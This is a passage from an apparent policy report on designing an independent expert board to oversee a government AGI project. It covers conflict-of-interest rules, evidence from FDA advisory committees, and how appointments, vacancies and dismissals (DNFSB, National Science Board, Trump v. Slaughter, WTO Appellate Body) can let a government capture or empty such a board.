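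Under the EU's rules, the Commission also judges panel members' conflicts of interest. The panel's secretariat, which the AI Office runs with another Commission department, identifies and manages them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the AI Act requires the AI Office to have a system for this. The AI Office may dismiss a member who breaks the independence rules. Nothing suggests that the AI Office has abused this power, but on a board that could block a government's project, the same arrangement would let the government investigate its own critics.

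The UN's rules for its scientific panel on AI are looser. The General Assembly's resolution requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and to keep doing so if appointed. It doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures, or members to sell shares or recuse themselves. António Guterres nevertheless told the panel's first meeting that "conflict-of-interest safeguards" supported its scientific independence, according to a UN press release.

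Governments broadly agreed on protecting the panel from large technology companies. Even so, Oweke points out in the Council on Foreign Relations article that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. The United Nations lists their posts:

- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya.
- Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind.
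- Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta.
- Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce and a professor at Stanford.

Only four of the 40 experts (10%) come from frontier laboratories, and no company has more than one. The cap of two experts per affiliation was not designed to keep out laboratory experts, so it did not exclude any of these four.

The EU's rules would probably have excluded at least two people besides these four. Andrei Neznamov works for Sberbank, which develops its own AI models, and Román Orús cofounded Multiverse Computing and is its chief scientist. That makes at least six people, or 15% of the panel. A strict reading might also exclude Leslie Teo, whose publicly funded programme in Singapore releases a language model. An AGI board probably should not treat Teo like an executive of a frontier laboratory, so its rules should specify which kinds of company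 they cover.

### Links to the laboratories' funders

Tucker and colleagues criticised the UN panel in July 2026 because its first report contained no declarations of members' individual interests. The report listed the panel's funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology sector) but not the amount or conditions of each contribution. Tucker and colleagues recommended publishing every member's declaration and setting up a standing committee on conflicts, with rules on recusal.

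The European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations of interests in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. IPCC authors make confidential declarations, which a standing committee reviews. Even the IPCC's system would make the UN's AI panel more convincing, because an identifiable committee would be responsible for acting on the declarations.

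The UN panel's safeguards may be better than its founding resolution suggests. Kahl (2026) writes in a newsletter article, *One Expert, Many Seats*, that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary. But outsiders still can't see which members agreed to recuse themselves, or from what.

*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), published by Byline Times on 25 September 2026, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the investigation. Acknowledging a conflict means that a member or the panel has a tie that needs managing, not that the tie changed the panel's findings.

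An indirect financial link between the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, and a frontier laboratory was public before the UN created the panel. LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded, received early donations from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The donations and the investment are documented, but it would be speculation to say they influenced Bengio's judgment. Tallinn has also funded work on the dangers of AI for years, and Bengio's warnings about frontier models are bad publicity for the companies that sell them.

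Funding from a laboratory's investors is difficult to regulate because so much AI safety research depends on it. Banning everyone with such funding would exclude a large share of the researchers who study catastrophic risk but leave most of those who don't. It would therefore make the board less worried about catastrophe, as would requiring machine-learning publications. A better rule is to require disclosure of the donor, the amount and the conditions. If one donor with laboratory shares provides, say, more than a quarter of an organisation's income, the organisation's staff could be ineligible until it finds other funders.

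### Evidence from drug advisory committees

The best evidence on whether experts' ties to companies change their votes comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether a new drug's benefits exceed its risks, then makes the final decision itself. Like the experts on an AGI governance board, they judge technical evidence about a product that a company badly wants approved.

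In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review, and members with ties to both that company and its competitors, against members with no ties.

Members tied only to the company were more likely to vote for the drug. Their odds (the chance of a favourable vote divided by the chance of an unfavourable one) were 1.49 times those of members without ties, which would raise a 50% chance of voting for the drug to 60%. If ties made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Members who served on an advisory board for that company alone had odds 4.97 times those of members without ties, which would raise a 50% chance to 83%.

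For members who also had ties to competitors, the odds were 1.16 times as high, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. Perhaps their interests cancelled out, or perhaps companies compete to hire experts who are independent-minded anyway. The result suggests that a tie to one firm is more worrying than ties to several, though it doesn't prove that members with several ties were unbiased.

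Suppose the example board needs five of its seven votes to approve a training run, and each member independently has a 50% chance of voting for it. The board then approves the run 23% of the time. This rises to 27% if two members have the average bias of people tied only to the company, and to 40% if those two have the bias of its advisers.

In an earlier study of 221 FDA committee meetings held between 2001 and 2004, Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) found smaller consequences. About 28% of committee members disclosed a conflict, but only 1% stood aside. Some types of conflict were weakly related to voting, and excluding the members with conflicts would not have changed the majority's decision at any of the meetings analysed. This is consistent with Pham-Kanter's results, since a modest bias in a few members rarely changes the result on a large committee, though it would matter more on a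 committee of seven.

In *Hidden conflicts?* (2018), the journalist Charles Piller examined 107 doctors who had voted on 28 drugs for the FDA. After the votes, 40 of them received more than $10,000 each in payments or research support from the makers of drugs their committees had backed, or from those companies' competitors. Seven received more than $1 million. Companies have good reasons to hire leading specialists, so these payments don't prove that anyone sold a vote. But a declaration made on the day of the vote could not have revealed payments that came later, which is the main argument for a cooling-off period after service.

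None of these studies randomly assigned ties to experts. A company may prefer to pay doctors who already like its drugs and would have voted for them anyway. But the FDA had already excluded some people with serious conflicts, so the studies may understate how much ties matter.

The comparison between ties to one firm and ties to many may also apply poorly to AI. A drug company often gains when an FDA committee rejects a competitor's product. Frontier laboratories could all gain from a board that accepted weak safety cases, because each would expect similar treatment later. An expert with grants from five laboratories might therefore be neutral between them and still favour the industry. The board shouldn't treat a wide spread of laboratory shares as harmless.

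### A researcher who left 18 months ago

Suppose a safety researcher left a frontier laboratory in June 2025 and applies for an expert seat in December 2026. The laboratory builds models for the project. The researcher has $2 million in vested shares, which the laboratory ordinarily can no longer take back, and no other tie to it.

| Rule | May the researcher take the seat now? | What happens to the shares? |
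|---|---|---|
| EU panel's rule | Yes, if no remaining contract could affect independence | The researcher declares them, and the declaration becomes public |
| UN panel's rule | Yes, and would not have had to leave the laboratory | The researcher discloses them to the UN |
| US rules for federal officials | Yes, but with little to do until the shares are gone | The researcher sells them or stands aside from decisions that affect their value |
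| Two-year cooling-off period | No, not for another six months | Nothing, unless a separate rule applies |
| Compulsory divestiture | Yes, after selling | The researcher sells them before the first vote |

Under US rules, federal officials generally avoid matters involving a former employer for one year, so that restriction would have ended in June 2026. The restriction on financial interests lasts as long as the researcher has the shares. It exempts only small holdings, and $2 million is far above the limit.

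A two-year cooling-off period alone would exclude this researcher today but admit them in June 2027, still holding $2 million in shares that the board's decisions could affect. Selling the shares would do more for independence than waiting another six months. A one-year period with a requirement to sell the shares would let the researcher serve now, while their knowledge is still fairly recent.

How easily the researcher can sell shares depends on the company. Anthropic's shares have traded on the stock market since November 2026, so they have a public price and plenty of potential buyers. But companies often forbid staff and early investors to sell for several months after going public, so the researcher might be unable to sell before the first vote. The board could let the researcher take the seat but not vote until the shares are sold, and set a fixed deadline for the sale.

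Researchers who hold equity in a frontier laboratory should sell it before they see any confidential information as board members. The board would learn about failed safety tests and delayed training runs before investors did. A researcher who still held equity after such a briefing would have to either keep the conflict of interest or risk an accusation of insider trading by selling.

Shares in an unlisted company are harder to deal with. The owner usually needs the company's permission to sell, or has to wait until the company organises a sale, so the laboratory has some power over a researcher who holds its shares. If the laboratory can decide who takes part in the next sale, a board member hoping to sell $2 million of shares has a strong reason to stay on good terms with it.

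Moving the shares to a blind trust achieves little at first. An independent trustee manages them without telling the researcher what it does, but the researcher knows what went in and can guess that the trustee hasn't found a buyer. The project could buy the shares itself, but that would increase the government's financial interest in the laboratory that the board oversees.

A fixed-value agreement might work better. An independent valuer prices the shares on the day of appointment, for example at $2 million. When the researcher sells, any gain above that amount goes to charity and an insurance fund makes up any loss, so the researcher ends up with $2 million whatever the board decides. Laboratories or taxpayers would have to pay for the insurance, and valuers can easily misprice a private AI company, so this should be a last resort for people the board especially needs. If the laboratory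 won't permit any workable arrangement, the researcher shouldn't serve.

The researcher should also get a written release from any non-disparagement terms that would restrict board work. A laboratory could then block a candidate by withholding the release, so laboratories that want contracts with the project should have to grant it automatically.

### How strict the exclusion should be

The strictest rule would exclude everyone with direct ties to industry. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended this for the UN panel's expert committee, and recommended excluding people with direct ties to government as well. A strict rule is easy to understand, leaves little room for favouritism, and protects the board's reputation. A government that lost an important vote would immediately look for grounds to allege conflict or bias.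 The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that such allegations can undermine a report even when the panel is fully competent.

The case against strict rules is that only a few organisations have built the largest models, and a board without anyone who has worked at one of them might not notice when a laboratory leaves an awkward test result out of its safety case. Former employees also know where their old colleagues tend to cut corners, and some left because they were worried about that.

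A board can learn some of what laboratory staff know without giving them a vote. The EU panel, for example, may hold a hearing with outside parties if at least three members request it, and it must publish the conclusions. Hearing witnesses is a reasonable substitute for appointing current employees but a poorer one for appointing former employees, because members who have not worked at a laboratory may not know which questions to ask.

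Strict rules could also help the government gain a majority. Suppose 20 of the example board's 48 independent candidates have worked for a laboratory and none of the government's 12 has. Excluding the 20 leaves a pool of 40. The government's chance of a majority on a randomly drawn board rises from 2.5% to 10%, without any interference in the process.

But this happens only if the rules ignore ties to the government. Suppose six of the government's 12 candidates are its own employees and the rules exclude them too. The pool then has 34 people, six of them aligned with the government, and the chance of an aligned majority falls to about 1%. The best answer to the objection is therefore to apply the same standards to both kinds of employer. A civil servant in the ministry that runs the project has as clear a conflict as a laboratory's chief scientist.

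Public research money creates similar ties, though people tend to worry about them less. According to Kahl, a UK government programme for AI safety research awarded LawZero up to £697,756 while Bengio sat on the programme's advisory board. A minister told the House of Lords that the board had no role in choosing grants, but did not address a question about declarations and recusals. The grant went to the organisation, not to Bengio personally, and may have been entirely proper. Still, a national AGI board should require members to declare grants from the host government in the same detail as grants from a laboratory.

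The board should exclude current employees of frontier laboratories and of the government bodies that run or fund the project, and admit former employees after a year. It should also require members to sell any shares they hold in the laboratories. Excluding everyone with a public grant would be too strict, because it would remove most professors. The board could instead limit grants from any one laboratory or ministry to, for example, a fifth of a researcher's budget.

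Every such system needs some exceptions, and governments could abuse them. The FDA can grant waivers to experts whose knowledge it especially needs. Suppose 30 of the 60 people in the example board's pool have disqualifying ties, including six of the government's 12. If the rules exclude all 30, a random draw from the rest gives the government a majority about 1.6% of the time. If the government grants waivers only to its own six, the pool grows to 36 and the chance rises to 15%.

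The host government should have no say over waivers of the conflict-of-interest rules. A small ethics committee could decide them, with members that neither the government nor the laboratories can appoint or dismiss. The committee should publish each waiver with its reasons before the candidate enters the pool. Candidates it excludes should be able to appeal to a court.

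## Appointment, empty seats and removal

A government that could not influence the nominations can still refuse to appoint the nominees, leave their seats empty, dismiss them later or decline to renew their terms. If members must be sworn in before they take office, the official who administers the oath can block them. In 2015 Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, refused to swear in judges whom the outgoing parliament had elected to the Constitutional Tribunal, and swore in the new majority's choices instead. The tribunal ruled that three of the original elections were valid, but those three judges never sat. Members of an AGI governance board should therefore take office automatically on a fixed date, without needing an oath before the head of government or a certificate from a ministry.

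### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), one of Hastings-Woodhouse's models for an AGI board, shrank from three members to one in 2025, though the president dismissed no one. Congress created it in 1988 to review safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites. It cannot give orders, but the energy secretary must answer its formal recommendations in writing, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

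Under the board's founding law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the president nominates and the Senate confirms five experts in nuclear safety. No more than three may belong to the same party, and none may work for the department or have significant financial ties to it or its contractors. Congress added the National Academy of Sciences' advisory list in 2019.

The academy's list does not speed up appointments. The two members whom GAO interviewed in 2025 had each waited more than a year between nomination and confirmation. A five-year term begins when the previous one ends, even if the seat is empty. The newest member, Patricia Lee, took her seat in September 2024, nearly two years into her term, so she had about three years left.

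The board has not had all five members since 2017. It first lost its quorum of three in October 2023, under President Biden, and regained it in July 2024. The chair, Joyce Connery, left in January 2025, which reduced the board to two members. The term of the acting chair, Thomas Summers, ended on 18 October, which left Lee as the only member, as Shetty reported in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (2025).

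Summers would not have had to leave under the old rules, which let members stay until their successors took office. The 2019 law lets them stay only if their departure would cause the board to lose its quorum. The board had already lost its quorum, so the exception didn't apply. Lee will face the same problem when her term ends, probably in late 2027. If nobody has joined her by then, the board will have no members.

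When the board lacks a quorum, the law lets the chair exercise most of its powers for one year. To make a formal recommendation, the chair must first notify Congress, wait 30 days and get another member's agreement. GAO found that after the year ends, the board can essentially offer only non-binding advice, which the secretary can ignore without a written answer. Lee had no fellow members from October 2025, so she could not make a formal recommendation even before the year ended in January 2026. GAO also lists hearings among the lost powers, although the statute lets fewer than three members hold them.

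A president has 180 days after a term expires to nominate a successor. A president who misses this deadline must send a Senate committee a report with the reasons and a plan, and then another report every 90 days. In November 2025 the NRC Office of the Inspector General reported that the Senate had received no nominations (*The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges*, 2025). Summers had heard from administration sources that two people were under consideration, according to Exchange Monitor's *Departing DNFSB acting head cautiously optimistic on watchdog's future*. In mid-September 2026 the board still had only one confirmed member, according to nuclear-news' *New Mexico lawmakers warn of 'urgent threat' over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls* (2026).

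The harm from the vacancies is hard to gauge. The board's roughly 110 staff have kept working, including inspectors who live near five of the sites. A GAO director told Malone that, as of October 2025, GAO had seen no evidence that safety had worsened (*Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction*). But between January and June 2026 the department denied the board access or information eight times, for example by excluding it from safety meetings held every two weeks. The chair complained to Congress about missing schedules of highly hazardous activities (Neugeboren, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, 2026). In August the department issued 46 new or revised directives, and a committee of New Mexico's legislature objected that these weakened safety rules.

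The department had also tried to limit access in earlier years, when the board had more members, so the vacancies may not be the cause, though they probably didn't help. Board officials had warned GAO that the department might take the board's letters less seriously if it lacked a full panel of experts.

Under current law, a president who fails to nominate someone for an empty seat faces no penalty, while the board is weakened and the department it reviews gets less scrutiny. The law for an AGI project should instead place the consequences on the project, by barring it from starting a new training run while its board lacks a quorum.

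### The National Science Board

Dismissal empties a board much faster. On 24 April 2026, all 22 members of the National Science Board received emails saying their positions were "terminated, effective immediately", as Ramakrishnan reported in *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing the National Science Foundation* (2026). The board oversees the National Science Foundation, a funder of basic research, and approves its large spending decisions within a budget of about $9 billion, according to Eos' *Trump Terminates Entire National Science Board*. It therefore had more power than either of the nuclear boards. The foundation had no director or deputy director at the time, so the dismissals left it without top leadership.

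By law, members must be eminent in their fields and have established records of distinguished service. The president is supposed to consider recommendations from the National Academy of Sciences and other organisations but may choose anyone who qualifies. Members serve six-year terms, and a third of the terms expire every two years. Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration* explains that staggering the terms avoids complete turnover. Staggering works only if the president lets members finish their terms, and the law sets no limit on dismissals.

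The emails gave no reason, but the White House gave one the following Monday, according to Times Higher Education's *National Science Foundation's future in doubt after board cull* (2026). Particle.news' *Trump Ousts Entire National Science Board, Citing Supreme Court Ruling* identifies the ruling it cited as *Arthrex*, a 2021 case about patent judges. The Supreme Court held that officials whose decisions no superior can review need Senate confirmation. National Science Board members have not needed it since 2012, so the White House had a serious legal point. But any replacements Trump appointed under the same law would have the same defect, so the argument supports changing the law better than it supports dismissing the members.

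A dismissed member who sued would probably lose. In 2021 President Biden removed Roger Severino, a Trump appointee, from the council of a federal advisory agency before his three-year term ended. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that a fixed term alone doesn't protect a member from dismissal.

### Binding power under the US Constitution

Congress could write better rules for an AGI board, but the Constitution limits what those rules can do. Anyone who holds a continuing federal post and exercises significant legal authority is an "officer". The president must nominate the most senior ones, called principal officers, and the Senate must confirm them. Congress may give the power to appoint inferior officers, who work under a superior, to the president alone, a court or a department head.

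An academy, an electorate of researchers or a random draw cannot by itself fill a seat on a US board with the final say over training runs, because the president would have to nominate the person chosen. It is less clear whether Congress could require the president to do so. Presidents have objected to laws that make them choose from someone else's list, and a list of one name would be the easiest to challenge. The Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board's binding list is less open to challenge because that board only advises.

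Senators could get around this by promising to confirm only people the academy or the electorate had chosen, much as Poland's parliament did for its judges in 2026. However, a later majority would not have to keep the promise.

*Kennedy v. Braidwood* (2025) concerned the US Preventive Services Task Force, a group of experts to whom Congress gave binding power without making them principal officers. The recommendations of its 16 medical experts determine which preventive care most insurers must cover for free. By law, the members are independent and, as far as practicable, free of political pressure. Employers who objected to covering certain drugs argued that the president and Senate should have appointed the members.

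The Supreme Court upheld the task force by six votes to three, reasoning that its members were inferior officers because the health secretary could dismiss them at will and block their recommendations before they took effect. The experts kept their seats because they were less independent than the statute suggested. Within two weeks the secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had postponed their next meeting. An AGI board could have the same legal status only if an official could overrule it, and in a federal project that official would work for the president.

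Making the experts principal officers would free them from such a superior, but it would not protect them from the president. A 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, allowed Congress to forbid presidents to dismiss members of certain commissions without cause. The Supreme Court overruled it by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who exercises it must answer to the president, who can enforce this by dismissing them.

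The case was about the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates businesses, and the Court did not define the outer limits of executive power. A board that could halt a federal project would probably fall within those limits. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court let the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, keep their protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AGI board would lack.

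Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority, and the Congressional Research Service suggests both. If the law forbade any large training run without the votes of five Senate-confirmed members of the example board, the president could dismiss all seven members at once but could not start a run until the Senate had confirmed at least five replacements. The law should also rule out acting members, whom the president could otherwise appoint without Senate confirmation.

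This rule would fail if the Senate confirmed anyone the president nominated, and it would slow the project. A president who feared losing a race with China would press Congress to repeal it. Even so, Congress should pass the rule before the project starts. Justice Gorsuch pointed out in *Slaughter* that a president would probably veto a later attempt to take power back, so Congress would need two thirds of both houses to override it.

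### What a treaty could do differently

Members of an international board would ordinarily not be US officers, so a treaty could let an academy or a random draw appoint them and could forbid their own governments to dismiss them. Judges of the International Court of Justice already have this protection from dismissal. A judge loses office only if all the other judges agree that he or she no longer meets the required conditions, and judges stay until they are replaced. The national groups that nominate the judges lack this protection. American opponents of a treaty might still argue that a foreign board cannot constitutionally bind a federal agency. The partners should settle that question before the project depends on the answer.

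Seats on treaty bodies can also stay empty. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, has seven seats and needs three members to decide a case. The organisation's member states appoint members by consensus, so any one state can block a candidate. In 2016 the United States refused to renew the term of Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member, and openly objected to his rulings. It then blocked all new appointments from 2017. The body lost its quorum in December 2019, and its last member left in November 2020.

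Governments that lost trade cases then appealed to the empty body, which stopped the rulings from taking effect because nobody could hear the appeals. An AGI treaty should never require the host's consent to each appointment, and its experts should serve terms that no government can renew.

Written protection against removal can also work too slowly. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whom it accused of mismanagement. Member states dismissed him by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled the following year that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but by then he had a successor.

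The host would also control the buildings and the computers. A treaty can give the experts secure seats and a right to information, but the host could still withhold it. The US Department of Energy has denied information to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board despite a statute granting the board "prompt and unfettered access". The other partners would need a way to put pressure on the host, such as withholding money or chips until it restored access.

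### How dismissal defeats a fair draw

Suppose the founders fill the example board by lot and draw again to replace anyone who leaves, but let the government dismiss members at will. Each draw has roughly a 1 in 5 chance of producing a government-aligned member, so the government needs about five draws to get each one. The exact average is 4.7 if dismissed members don't return to the pool, because each dismissal then leaves fewer independents among the remaining candidates.

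The first draw gives the government an average of 1.4 seats. To reach a majority of four, it would have to dismiss about 12 people on average, and to fill all seven seats, about 26. If it instead dismissed all the independent members at once and redrew their seats, and did this three times, it would end up with slightly more than four seats on average. The low chance (2.5%) of an aligned majority in a single fair draw therefore offers little protection when the government can keep ordering new draws.

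Publishing the order of the reserve list makes it easier for a government to use dismissals to change the board's views, because it can count how many it would take to reach a candidate who agrees with it. The board should fill seats from the list after deaths and resignations but hold a fresh draw after a dismissal, so that the government knows only the odds of getting such a candidate.

Limiting the number of dismissals would do more. At one dismissal a year, the government would need about 12 years to get its majority, which is longer than most governments last. A treaty could set this limit, but a US statute probably couldn't after *Slaughter*. The limit also wouldn't help the person the government dismisses in a given year, or reassure colleagues who wonder who will be next.

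### Deadlines, terms and staying on

Several rules can stop a government from emptying a board by failing to appoint members. The most direct is appointment by default. Under the UN's standard rules for commercial arbitration, a party that fails to choose its arbitrator within 30 days can lose the choice to an outside body. Under an AGI treaty, the committee's nominees could similarly take their seats after 60 days unless the appointing authority had rejected them on one of a few permitted grounds.

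Default appointment favors whoever prepared the names. In Mexico the ruling party had little reason to compromise in 2023 because it liked the shortlists for the fallback draw. Under the UN Convention against Torture, a government whose expert leaves the monitoring committee early picks a replacement from its own nationals, and the other states are taken to approve unless at least half of them object within six weeks. That rule fills seats quickly but leaves the choice to a government. In the United States, principal officers can't be appointed by default, because neither the president's nomination nor the Senate's consent can be inferred from silence.

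Letting members stay until someone replaces them would have kept Summers on the DNFSB. But a government that likes a member can leave that person in office for years by never choosing a successor. A member whose term has expired is also easy to replace, so they may vote cautiously to avoid being replaced. The founders could let members stay for up to a year and then have the seat filled by default.

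Staggered terms protect a board less than they seem to if the government makes the appointments. On a board with seven seats, seven-year terms and one vacancy a year, a government in office for four years fills four seats, a majority. The Federal Reserve Board also has seven seats, but its terms last 14 years and one ends every two years, so a president normally makes two appointments in a four-year term. An AI expert appointed for 14 years could be badly out of date by the end, but shorter terms are safe only if someone other than the government fills the seats.

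Members should also serve a single term, so that nobody needs a government's approval to continue, and each term should start when the member takes the seat. Otherwise a government could shorten a term by delaying the appointment, as happened to Lee. Vacancies would then gradually bunch together, but appointment by default would keep the delays short.

### The case for removal

A board whose members nobody could dismiss would also be dangerous. A member might leak a model, hide shares in a laboratory, stop attending meetings or become too ill to serve. Members can also make a board useless by fighting. GAO describes two outside reviews of the DNFSB in 2018 that traced its poor performance mainly to hostility among its members. The board's score for staff engagement and satisfaction was about 39 out of 100 in 2017. Congress ended members' right to stay on indefinitely, partly to remove uncooperative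 ones. All of them have since left, and by 2024 the score had risen to 70, though better management probably contributed to the rise. The new rule later forced Summers off the board, but it addressed a real problem.

The majority in *Slaughter* also argued more broadly that officials who exercise the government's power should answer to someone whom voters can remove. This is a fairly strong objection to letting seven experts stop a project that an elected government considers vital. If the experts are wrong, the country may lose years, and voters cannot punish them.

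A government that can dismiss experts for error will tend to find errors in the votes it dislikes, so the grounds for removal should be limited to misconduct, incapacity, repeated absence and concealed conflicts of interest. For a multinational project, a panel of three judges from different countries would be the better choice to decide each case. The appointing authority should not decide, and neither should the board, because friends may protect a guilty colleague and a majority could expel its critics. The panel should hear the case within a month, and the member should keep voting until it rules, unless it orders a suspension. The judges should also review any withdrawal of a member's security clearance, because the government could otherwise use it to avoid the panel.

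In a US project, the president could probably ignore such a panel, and the quorum rule would have to do most of the work.

Mistaken decisions need a remedy other than removal. The legislature, or three quarters of the partner states, could be allowed to overrule a particular decision in a public vote after reading the board's reasons. A government that was sure the experts had misjudged a safety case could then ask for permission to go ahead, and the same experts would stay in office to assess the next model.
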